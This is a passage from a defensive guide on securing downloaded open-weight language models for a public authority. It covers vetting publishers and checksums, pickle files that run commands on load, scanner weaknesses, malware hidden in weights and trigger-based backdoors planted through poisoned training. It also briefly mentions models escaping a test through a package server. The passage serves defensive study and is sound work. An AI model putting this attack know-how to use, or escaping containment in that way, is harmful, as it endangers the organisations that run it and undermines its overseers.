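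Suppose each of the 2,000 staff has three files summarised in an eight-hour day, and each summary takes half a minute. About six summaries will then run at once on average, so the authority plans for ten, which need 52 gigabytes of memory. In total, the 16-bit model requires 112 gigabytes and the 4-bit model 67. The 16-bit model fits on two 80-gigabyte graphics cards and the 4-bit model on one. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size cuts the total by only 40 per cent, because the memory for the files stays the same. It may also make the summaries less accurate, and the authority can find out only by comparing both versions on its own files.

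| | Public chatbot | Qualified cloud | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the case files | The AI provider | The cloud provider, on machines the authority rents | Nobody outside the authority |
| Who chooses and replaces the model | The AI provider | The authority | The authority |
| Memory the authority must pay for directly | None | 67 or 112 GB, rented | 67 or 112 GB, bought, plus spare capacity |
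| Who patches and monitors | The AI provider | The provider for the hardware, the authority for its own software | The authority |
| ANSSI's advice for sensitive data | Do not use (R34) | Use a SecNumCloud provider (R14) | Permitted if security matches the data (R11) |

The hardware for the own-server option is modest for an organisation of this size, but it will cost more than one or two graphics cards. ANSSI recommends reserving graphics processors for the AI system and keeping separate environments for deployment and production. The authority would need at least a second, smaller machine for testing, and probably a spare for the main one. It would also need someone to answer alarms outside office hours. In the cloud, it could rent more capacity as demand grew, and the provider would replace broken cards, but the authority would first have to find a qualified provider with suitable graphics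 processors.

Hosting the model on its own servers is the better choice if the authority keeps the case files in its own data centre and its security team works round the clock, because the files then stay on a network the team already defends. Without that team, the qualified cloud is safer. The authority in the example has both, so it decides to host the model itself. It starts with the 16-bit version so that it can compare the compressed one against it. Following ANSSI's recommendation R15, it also keeps a procedure under which caseworkers read the files themselves if the system fails.

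## Choosing a model, a publisher and a download source

A hub may list altered copies of a model next to the developer's own release, so the authority's technicians have to decide whose files to download. The agencies mainly advise choosing a source the organisation trusts, but they say little about how to tell which sources deserve trust. Most of the checks they recommend can show that a file arrived unaltered, but not that it was sound when its publisher uploaded it.

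### What the agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends models from trusted and reputable providers where possible. It considers this a simple and effective way to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of a poisoned or altered model. It also tells organisations to treat everything they take from the web as untrusted. A publisher's reputation can help an organisation decide what to download, but staff should still handle every downloaded file with suspicion, since an attacker may have broken into a reputable publisher's account.

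ASD also prefers publishers who describe where their training data came from and how they tested the model for safety and bias. It asks organisations to consider who owns a component, because the owner can influence its performance or bias, and ownership may change. A new owner can't alter the copy on the authority's server but will decide what goes into the next version. Neither ASD's guidance nor ANSSI's recommendations on mapping components distinguish models by country of origin.

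ANSSI recommends that an organisation map everything linked to the model, such as software libraries, data sources and connected applications (R2). It also recommends assessing how far the organisation can trust each library and external module (R3) and any outside data, including the datasets used to test the model (R4).

Neither R3 nor R4 mentions a pre-trained model, although ANSSI warns elsewhere in the guide about untrusted companies that train models. An organisation that followed the two recommendations literally would assess the inference server's libraries but not the 60 gigabytes of weights. It makes sense to add the model to the map, along with the smaller files that come with it. These include the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the chat template, which arranges a request in the format the model expects.

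### What "trusted" means when anyone can upload

Anyone can open an account on a model hub, so a model's presence there is no evidence that its publisher can be trusted. None of the agencies gives criteria precise enough for two IT departments to reach the same verdict on the same publisher. ASD does not define "trusted" or "reputable", and ANSSI asks for a level of confidence but provides no scale. For datasets, a footnote in ANSSI's guide cites criteria from CNIL, the French data protection authority, and *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes a standard way to document datasets. The guide has no equivalent footnote for models.

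Specialists ran into the same gap in a crisis exercise that ANSSI held on 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with 50 facilitators and observers. In this tabletop exercise, facilitators revealed a fictional crisis in stages and the participants discussed what they would do. In the first part, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model for office tasks, and an AI office assistant leaked data. In the second, a state attacker compromised a critical control system at an airport by poisoning its video surveillance data.

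ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* records that participants, when asked how they would choose a model or supplier, pointed to a lack of standardised security criteria. They would look at the model's size, complexity, training data and licence, and at how active the community around an open-source model is. They valued being able to inspect open-source code, but thought that open-source models might have more flaws and that attackers might exploit them sooner. The user's own technical staff would have to understand the model's dependencies, follow security alerts and apply fixes quickly.

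Fixing a model can be harder than fixing ordinary software. Participants noted that an update may disrupt a customer's own fine-tuning, and considered stronger filters or a temporary replacement model instead. This gives the authority a reason to prefer a publisher likely to keep releasing new versions.

ANSSI concludes that customers have a responsibility to verify what they use, especially with open-source models, whose code they can examine. This is more realistic for code than for weights, because a technician can read a short loading script in an afternoon but can't find a backdoor by reading 30 billion numbers. The conclusions summarise a discussion and bind neither the participants nor the organisers. They are good evidence of what specialists worry about, but nobody at the exercise tested a method for vetting publishers.

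An organisation can often check whether an account belongs to the company it is named after. It is harder to judge whether that company is careful and honest, and the organisation will have to rely on the company's record and what it publishes about its models. The best-documented bad downloads involve the easier question of who owns the account.

### Lookalikes and abandoned names

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's model card (the page that describes a model) copied OpenAI's almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows,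 the script silently fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the program was named as if it verified a checksum.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but weaker evidence about the downloads, since the researchers don't show who made them. Still, someone who had faked the likes had the same reason to fake the downloads, so the number of real victims could be far below 244,000. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

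ASD mentions lookalike names only in its section on AI software, but the trick evidently works for models too. Choosing a popular model does not protect against it, because the impostor was first on the trending list.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Five had "GGUF" in their names. GGUF is a format people commonly use to share compressed models for their own machines. The attackers were therefore offering the sort of file the authority might search for, including supposed copies of a 35-billion-parameter model from the well-known Qwen family.

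An attacker can also take over a genuine name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of an account its owner had deleted. An attacker who did so could upload their own version under the old model name, and any program that fetched the model by name would then download it.

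The risk is harder to notice if the author has transferred the model to another account, for example after a company takeover. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops working and the programs fetch the attacker's model. When a model is deleted without a transfer, downloads fail until somebody recreates the name, which warns users.

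Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Most people would trust a large cloud company's catalogue, yet both services offered models whose authors no longer had accounts on Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing hidden code and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, but in September 2025 the researchers warned that anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk.

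### What a checksum proves

Checksums and digital signatures are the agencies' usual answer to tampering. ASD recommends both for models. ANSSI's R20 asks organisations to protect the integrity of the model's files and to check regularly that nobody has altered them. A checksum works as follows:

1. The publisher runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, and publishes the number.
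2. The organisation downloads the file and runs the same function on its copy.
3. If the numbers match, the copy is identical to the file the publisher used. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one.

A matching checksum rules out damage or tampering between the publisher and the organisation, as long as the published checksum is genuine. Anyone who controls the repository can replace both the file and its checksum, so the fake Privacy Filter could have displayed correct checksums for all its files. The check is more informative if the organisation gets the checksum from another source, such as the developer's own website.

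### What a signature adds

To sign a file, the publisher combines the file's hash with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. An attacker who takes over the repository can't forge the signature without stealing the private key. But the downloader still needs evidence that the key belongs to the publisher. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a framework for signing software, which can provide this evidence by packaging the signature with a chain of certificates.

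Outsiders could not always carry out this check on Hugging Face. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), the hub let users sign their changes but did not publish their public keys, so the researchers had to trust the signature status shown on Hugging Face's website. Sigstore and NVIDIA now both offer model signing, in which the signature covers a list of the hashes of all the files in a release.

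It matters which files the list includes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave chat templates and configuration files unsigned. The attack in that study worked through the unsigned files. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack. ANSSI applies R20 to every file the system needs to work properly, including scripts, which fits this finding well.

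ASD warns that all these methods only check that a file matches its source, so they cannot detect changes made before publication. A developer who doesn't know that someone has poisoned the training data will still sign the resulting model, and the signature will be valid. ASD mentions lineage tracking, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation, but says such methods are still in development.

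### Why a signature does not carry over to a compressed copy

Compressing (quantising) a model changes the file's checksum, so the developer's signature does not apply to the compressed copy. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature proves only who published it. Someone who had planted a backdoor during compression could also sign the result validly. To confirm that a copy is faithful, somebody has to compress the original weights in the same way and get an identical file.

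Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no usable model file. None of the other 198 recorded the software environment the publisher used to compress the model, and the GGUF format has no field for it. The missing details affect the result because some machines combine a multiplication and an addition into one step while others perform them separately, which changes the rounding and eventually the stored weights.

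Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. They could recreate only one using the information on the model pages and the files those pages offered. After adding the rounding setting and, where necessary, the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they could recreate seven of the eight exactly on a computer with a standard x86 processor. This is good evidence that the publisher had compressed those seven honestly. The eighth matched none of the setups they tried. An unrecorded setting is the likely reason, but the mismatch alone doesn't rule out tampering.

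Accepting a near match instead could let an attacker change many weights undetected. Untampered copies from different machines differ slightly, and in Liu and Tsai's tests, changes to up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could be indistinguishable from those differences. The same share of the authority's model would be 60 million weights. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change at all.

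### Keeping a registry of approved versions

Because these checks take time, an organisation should do them once and keep the result. ASD recommends keeping a registry of the specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and testing each new version before approving it. Staff then take models from the registry instead of the hub.

A registry needs to contain the model files, because a list of names alone would have the weakness that Saraf and Balassiano found in the cloud companies' catalogues. They recommend scanning and verifying a model, then copying it to storage the organisation controls. For programs that must still fetch a model from the hub, they recommend specifying the version by its commit, an identifier for one saved state of the repository. The identifier depends on the repository's contents, so an impostor's repository with the same name would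 not contain it, and the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong model. They also suggest searching the organisation's code for model names, which can appear in default settings and comments.

### AI bills of materials and what publishers leave blank

ASD tells organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and to choose models that come with one. The agencies had not agreed in detail on what an AIBOM should contain until 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June 2025, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements on 12 May 2026. Italy and Germany led the work, and the publishers include ANSSI, BSI, the UK's NCSC and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, but Australia is not a member of the G7.

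ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 50 voluntary elements, in seven groups, as information that organisations can reasonably expect to receive. For a downloaded model, the most useful are the producer's name, the hash of the model file, the licence and the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. Other elements cover the origin of each dataset and how its creators collected it, but none covers the producer's country.

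The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lets whoever compiles a bill of materials write "unknown" for several elements, including the version and the hash. This is more honest than guessing, but it means that a bill of materials can follow the format and still contain very little information. The group says that a bill of materials is not enough to improve security unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

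Public model pages currently supply only part of the information an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) calls for. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an automatic tool from the security foundation OWASP, which gathers what it can from a model's public pages and scores completeness out of 100. The average score was 54. This overstates how much is documented, because the lowest score was 47 and every model got full marks for basic fields such as the document's own version and serial number. Documentation specific to AI, such as training data and limitations, was only about 20 per cent complete on average.

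| Information | Who can supply it for a downloaded model | Share of AIBOMs that contain it, in Erfan and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The publisher | 73% |
| Training datasets | The original developer | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | The original developer | 25% |
| A description with real content | The publisher | 0.2% |
| How data flows through the finished system | The organisation that runs it | Not measured |

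The figures may understate what publishers disclose, since a developer could have described its data in a research paper that the tool did not read. But some of the missing information is hard to get. Someone who compresses another company's model usually can't know what data that company used, and the company may keep this secret for commercial or legal reasons. Even if it published a dataset's hash, outsiders would need the dataset itself to check it.

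The agencies also expect organisations to ask for ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs). CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), dated 29 July, lists ASD, the Cyber Centre, ANSSI and BSI as co-authors, but not the UK's NCSC. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), the elements also apply to open-source and AI software, and organisations that buy or run software should request SBOMs that meet them. The authority has no contract that would let it insist on an SBOM, but it can run the OWASP tool on the model and see which fields stay empty.

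### The official release or a 4-bit copy

The authority has found the 30-billion-parameter model it wants in two places. The developer offers the 16-bit version, and a stranger with many followers offers a 4-bit copy in GGUF format. The authority could also compress the official release itself.

| | Official 16-bit release | Stranger's 4-bit copy | 4-bit copy made by the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
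| Download at 1 gigabit per second | 60 GB, 8 minutes | 15 GB, 2 minutes | Uses the official release |
| Who has altered the weights since release | Nobody, if the checksum is right | The stranger | The authority |
| What the developer's signature covers, if there is one | The files the authority runs | Nothing the authority runs | The files the authority starts from |
| Can the authority repeat the compression exactly? | Not needed | Only if it obtains or works out every setting | Yes, if it records every setting |

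Using the stranger's copy would save six minutes of downloading and the work of compressing the model, but the authority would have to trust someone it can't identify and weights it can't check. Most such copies probably haven't been tampered with, and the seven that Liu and Tsai recreated matched their originals. But compressing a model of this size is a routine job for a server, so the authority can easily do it itself. If the developer publishes its own 4-bit version, the authority can use that instead.

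It therefore chooses the official release. To avoid lookalikes, the technicians start from the developer's website and follow its link to the hub. They note the commit, download every file into the quarantine environment and compare the checksums with those on the developer's site. The developer in this example publishes checksums but no signature, so they record that the files match but are unsigned.

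The authority wants to compare the 16-bit model with a compressed one, so it makes the 4-bit copy itself once the original has passed inspection. Two technicians do this separately on different machines, using the same software version and switching off the combined multiply-and-add step. In Liu and Tsai's tests, this setting produced identical files on both platforms they tried, with no measurable loss of quality. If the checksums match, neither technician has altered the weights unnoticed. A backdoor in the official release would still be in both copies, so the authority has to test for it separately.

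The authority's registry has a separate entry for each version, with the commit, the checksums, the licence and the name of the person who approved it. The entry for the 4-bit copy also lists the compression settings. In both entries, the training data is listed as "unknown" because the developer has published only a general description, and the official who approves them accepts that gap in writing.

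## Opening a downloaded model file safely

The authority's technicians now have files that match the developer's checksums. A program has to load those files before the model can summarise anything, and loading some formats runs instructions that somebody else wrote.

### How loading a model can run commands

A model in memory consists of numerical weights and a record of which layer each belongs to. Developers often keep settings and training records alongside them. Serialisation packs all of this into a file, and loading rebuilds it in memory.

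Python, the language most model developers use, has its own serialisation format, pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the original objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these instructions do routine work, such as creating a list or filling in a value. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file, because Python can't rebuild some complicated objects otherwise. The file can name almost any function on the machine, including those that pass commands to the operating system. An attacker can therefore make a file that loads a working model and also runs a command. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before anyone has used the model.

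Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. The file begins with an index giving the name, number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loader reads the index and copies the weights into memory. The format has no way to name a function, and the code that turns the weights into a working network comes from software the organisation has already installed. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the format passed independent security audits.

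PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, reduces the risk of pickle files with a weights-only mode, which refuses to call any function outside a short approved list. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, from January 2025, but Kellas and colleagues found that some libraries built on PyTorch switch it off so that their users' models keep loading. Technicians therefore need to check the setting.

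### What the agencies ask for

| Text | What to do with a model file | Signatories among the five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 2023, by the NCSC, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and others | Scan it, isolate it and treat it as untrusted code | All five |
| Deployment guide of April 2024, by the NSA and partners | Inspect it in a secure development zone before any use on the organisation's network | ASD, Cyber Centre, NCSC |
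| Generative AI guide of April 2024, by ANSSI | Use a format such as safetensors and forbid pickle (R6) | ANSSI |
| Supply chain guidance, revised March 2026, by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Use non-executable formats or weights-only loading where possible | ASD, Cyber Centre, NCSC |

ANSSI is the strictest. It prefers formats that strictly separate a model's parameters from executable code, and says in R6 that insecure formats such as pickle "should be forbidden". The Australian Signals Directorate would accept a pickle file if the organisation loads it in weights-only mode. The two older joint texts recommend isolation and scanning but do not rule out any format. One of them, the 2023 Guidelines from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, also advises organisations to check that a library has controls against untrusted models before adopting it.

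Canada's Cyber Centre signed all three joint texts, so a Canadian organisation can treat the Australian advice on formats as advice from its own country's agency. Germany's BSI signed only the Guidelines, but a German authority that wants a firm rule on formats can adopt France's R6.

ASD writes that secure formats and loading modes "rarely have significant downsides". Kellas and colleagues tested weights-only loading on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. It blocked every malicious model but also 95 of the harmless ones, more than a third. All 95 came from four libraries, which people use to label words in text, process audio and recognise objects in images. Every harmless model from the other 12 libraries loaded. ASD's claim therefore holds for many kinds of model, but a police force that wanted an object detector might find that it would not load.

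Even ANSSI's ban is easy to follow for large language models, because developers of well-known families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek now publish their weights in safetensors. But Kellas and colleagues found official releases that also included a pickle copy as a backup, and fine-tuned versions with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. An organisation that checks only the format of the main weights could easily miss these files.

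Pickle seems to be less common in newer models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one includes models of every age and relies on file extensions. People also still download the older repositories.

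### How many malicious files there are

ANSSI warns in *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (February 2026) that open models for writing code may be malicious or compromised and may install a backdoor, in the sense of hidden access to the computer, as soon as the user downloads them. A pickle file does nothing until a program loads it, but popular libraries download and load a model with a single command, so the user may not notice that these are separate steps. A model for any other purpose, such as summarising, could do the same if it comes in an unsafe format.

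For this warning, ANSSI cites a February 2024 post by the security company JFrog rather than a new French incident. JFrog had scanned models on Hugging Face and flagged about 100 worrisome ones, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

Later scans produced much larger numbers, but most of what they counted was harmless. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions for Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags anything that can run code, whatever the code does, so this is a count of risky files and doesn't measure how many were attacks. Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* points out that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

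JFrog (2025) examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96 per cent were false alarms. In the same month, JFrog announced finding 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. The company sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in making the others look bad.

However, Qin and colleagues, who work at universities, found much the same thing. The popular repositories they studied contained 9,544 pickle-based files. Hugging Face had marked 21 of these "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. They also inspected 685 files for which the hub had no valid scan result and found nothing malicious. They did not check by hand the 8,838 files marked "safe" or "caution", so some of those could be malicious.

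*From .pth to p0wned*, which the security company Rapid7 last updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran operating-system commands when loaded and gave an attacker access to the machine. Some other malicious files look more like experiments. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked unsafe. According to heise online's report *Hugging Face*, the researchers examined one of the two models, and it seemed to be a test of a new hiding method.

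The share of all models that are malicious is unknown, since nobody has inspected a random sample by hand, but these figures suggest that malicious files are rare, especially in popular repositories. The authority is unlikely to meet one in a well-known developer's official release, but opening just one could compromise a machine, so a simple precaution such as refusing pickle files is worthwhile.

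### How well scanners work

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them, and usually checks the functions they name against a list. If the list contains forbidden functions, attackers can look for a dangerous one it omits. If it contains permitted functions, the scanner flags every harmless model that uses a function not on the list.

Neither kind of list can deal with a function that has both good and bad uses, such as Python's getattr, which fetches part of an object by name. Many image recognition models can't be rebuilt without it, but attackers can also use it to reach a dangerous function. JFrog blames crude treatment of getattr for many of the false alarms on Hugging Face.

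Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files each scanner could scan. PickleScan's zero therefore excludes seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could scan because of how the files were packaged, although PyTorch and similar software would have opened them. An organisation should treat a file that its scanner cannot scan as having failed the check.

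If one file in every 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, would raise about 287 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have dismissed 200 alarms are likely to dismiss the next one too. JFrog reports that more than 28,000 models on the hub were labeled "suspicious" in March 2025 and argues that labeling so many leads people to ignore the label.

DITTO gets better results by following the file's instructions as the real loader would, but without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then asks a language model whether each questionable function serves a legitimate purpose. The researchers tested it on a collection they had assembled themselves, so the results may overstate its accuracy. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the language model: with GPT-4.1-nano instead of the usual one, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, whereas with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite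 it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but a more determined attacker might succeed.

Other tests found files that scanners missed. In the experiment by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious models. Five of them used functions not on its list, and three fetched the harmful part only during loading. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws in PickleScan that let malicious files get past it. When ReversingLabs found the malicious models, two of the hub's other scanners had reported no problem, and PickleScan apparently hadn't recognised the file as a pickle, according to heise online.

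In their deployment guide, the NSA and its partners recommend scanners made for AI, "if and when available". These scanners are now available and run in seconds. But a scan is weak evidence of whether a pickle file is safe, whether it raises an alarm or not. R6 avoids most of this problem because a technician can see whether a file is in safetensors format without judging anyone's intentions.

### Malware hidden in the weights

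An attacker can also hide malware in a model, a technique known as stegomalware. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that attackers can store pieces of the malware's code in the model's weights or metadata, which antivirus software may not scan, while the model performs as expected. An attacker who changed only the least significant bit of each weight in a 30-billion-parameter model could hide 3.75 gigabytes of data.

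Safetensors does not prevent attackers from hiding code in a model's weights, because the altered weights are still ordinary numbers. But the hidden code can't run by itself. Another program has to find the pieces, reassemble them and run the result. The attacker therefore also needs a way to run that program, such as a script in the same repository or a machine they already control. On a server that runs only software from other, trusted sources, the hidden code would most likely never run.

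The evidence for the threat of malware hidden in model weights comes mainly from laboratories. ASD gives no real case of it, though it illustrates serialisation attacks with malicious files found on a public platform. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a new hiding method, PermaNet, and describes it as one technique an attacker might use, not a complete attack.

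The same study proposes a defence that reorders the neurons in a layer and rearranges the connected weights to match. The network still gives essentially the same answers, but the new order scrambles any hidden code, so a program that looks for the pieces in their old positions recovers nonsense. Earlier work could do this for less than two thirds of a language model's parameters. The new method covers all of them by following the rearrangement through the whole network. In the study's tests, it defeated existing hiding methods as well as PermaNet, with little loss of performance.

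ASD recommends cruder methods, namely pruning (removing some of the weights), compression and fine-tuning, but warns that they often make the model perform worse. An organisation that uses any of them has to verify the original file before changing it and record a new checksum afterwards. The threat probably doesn't justify a separate step for the authority, and compressing the model to four bits, as it plans to, would disturb most hidden code anyway.

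### What a safe format does not fix

A repository usually contains more than weights. The fake Privacy Filter in the previous section caused harm through a script that users ran themselves, so safetensors weights would not have prevented it. ASD warns that attackers can also put malicious code in installation scripts and in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Some legitimate models load only if the user allows the library to run Python files from the repository, often through a setting called trust_remote_code. Turning it on lets the publisher run code on the user's computer, as a pickle file would.

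Chat templates are another risk. They are written in a small programming language, and software that processes them unsafely may run code that an attacker has put there. A GGUF file can contain a template as well as the weights, so it can carry this risk too. JFrog lists GGUF among the formats that can run code while the model is answering a request, so a file that loads without harm may still be unsafe. A template can also do damage without running any code, by adding hidden instructions to each request.

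The loading software may also have flaws. Protect AI describes one in Keras, a framework for building models, that let a model file run code despite Keras's security features. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a test of the scanners on Hugging Face, using files made to exploit such flaws in Keras and in Skops, a tool for sharing models. PickleScan and the general antivirus program ClamAV detected none of the files. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog caught some, but also flagged harmless Keras models. Updating the loading software promptly is a better defence against these flaws than scanning.

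Finally, safetensors preserves whatever the model learned in training, including any backdoor, so the authority has to test the model's behaviour separately.

### The authority's quarantine procedure

The agencies' texts contain most of the steps for admitting a model, but in different places. ASD's quarantine routine for outside data, with its dedicated isolated systems and automated tests, works for models too. ANSSI recommends separate networks, machines, storage and accounts for each phase of an AI system's life (R12), and the authority gives its quarantine environment the same separation. The full procedure is as follows:

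1. **Download.** The technicians use a tool that only copies files and doesn't load them, on a machine that can reach the hub but not the authority's network. The release includes a pickle file of training settings, which the authority doesn't need for summaries, so they delete it.
2. **Verify.** They compare the checksums, as in the previous section.
3. **Scan.** Two model scanners from different makers and an ordinary antivirus program check every file. If none of the model scanners can read a file, it fails. A technician reads the configuration and the chat template, which are short enough for a person to check.
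4. **Convert.** The weights are already in safetensors, so the authority skips this step. If the developer had offered only pickle, the technicians would have opened the file in weights-only mode on a disposable virtual machine with no network, saved the weights as safetensors and deleted the machine.
5. **Load without network access.** The technicians move the files to another virtual machine, on which they have already installed all the software. It has no connections at all, not even to a package server, the route by which OpenAI's models escaped from their test. With trust_remote_code off, the model summarises invented case files while monitoring software logs attempted connections, unexpected programs and changes to files.
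6. **Record.** The technicians write down the files, checksums, software versions and scan results. If they dismissed an alarm, they note who did so and why.
7. **Admit.** An official approves the model, and a technician copies only the approved files to the authority's registry, checks the checksums again and wipes the quarantine machines.

Other organisations may not be able to skip step 4, which is the riskiest because a converter has to load the pickle file first. Hugging Face has a tool that converts models and offers the result to their owners, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5 per cent of these offers. Organisations that want an older model may therefore have to convert it themselves.

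Step 5 could easily give false confidence. Malicious code might wait for a certain date or an Internet connection before acting, and an afternoon of testing with invented case files would not reveal it. The test is better at catching clumsy attacks and faults in the authority's own setup, so the authority relies more on having refused pickle files and outside scripts before the test began.

The technicians make the 4-bit copy inside the quarantine environment and put it through steps 3, 5, 6 and 7 as well, because it is a new file. The authority also keeps an encrypted copy of each release in tamper-proof storage, with the hashes and encryption keys in a separate vault, as the NSA and its partners advise. If anyone later doubts the model on the server, the technicians can compare it with a copy that an intruder on that server could not have changed.

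## Checking for backdoors and poisoned training

The quarantine procedure gives the authority good reason to believe that loading its model files won't compromise the machine, but little evidence of what the model will write when a caseworker gives it an unusual file. The authority has to look for hidden behaviour in another way, and it needs to know how much that search can achieve.

### How a model learns a backdoor

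In each step of training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which a trigger comes just before the desired response. The error on those examples shrinks only if the model learns to respond to the trigger. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so almost nothing in the rest of the training corrects the response. The model can learn to react to the trigger and still learn to summarise well.

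BSI's *Automatisiertes Fahren Abbildung 3*, a diagram about automated driving, illustrates the same mechanism with images. The attacker adds mislabeled images that contain a yellow sticky note to the training data. The trained system then misclassifies images with the note but works normally on all others, so the manipulation is hard to notice in tests.

The backdoor and its trigger exist only as adjustments to weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, so the finished model contains no backdoor code or stored copy of the trigger. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions won't detect the backdoor, and a matching checksum only confirms that the file, including any backdoor, was copied intact. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way as the original training, so an attacker can also fine-tune a backdoor into a published model and upload the result as an ordinary copy.

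### What the agencies warn about

ANSSI warns that an untrusted supplier could train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query. In two other scenarios in the same guide, the developer is instead the victim of an attacker, who either poisons one of its data sources or breaks into the development environment and alters the model's parameters directly.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide model poisoning by its effect:

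- Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general. The authority would get poor summaries of everything.
- Targeted poisoning adds bias or makes the model worse on particular subjects, such as files about one group of people.
- Backdoor poisoning makes the model behave abnormally only when a hidden trigger activates it.

ASD writes that such changes "can be hard to detect before testing", which suggests that testing will reveal them. That is reasonable for the first kind and often for the second. But Germany's BSI says in the January 2025 edition of its survey that testing for backdoors remains a significant challenge, because the behaviour may appear only at a specific time or in a particular setting.

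BSI says that attackers can poison more than the training data and the weights. They can also poison documents that a model consults, tools that prepare its inputs, and the evaluation models that developers use to grade answers during fine-tuning. A developer who uses a poisoned evaluation model from a public source could unknowingly give its own model a backdoor. Even a translation program or spelling checker that cleans up training text could introduce poisoned data.

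### Whether it has happened

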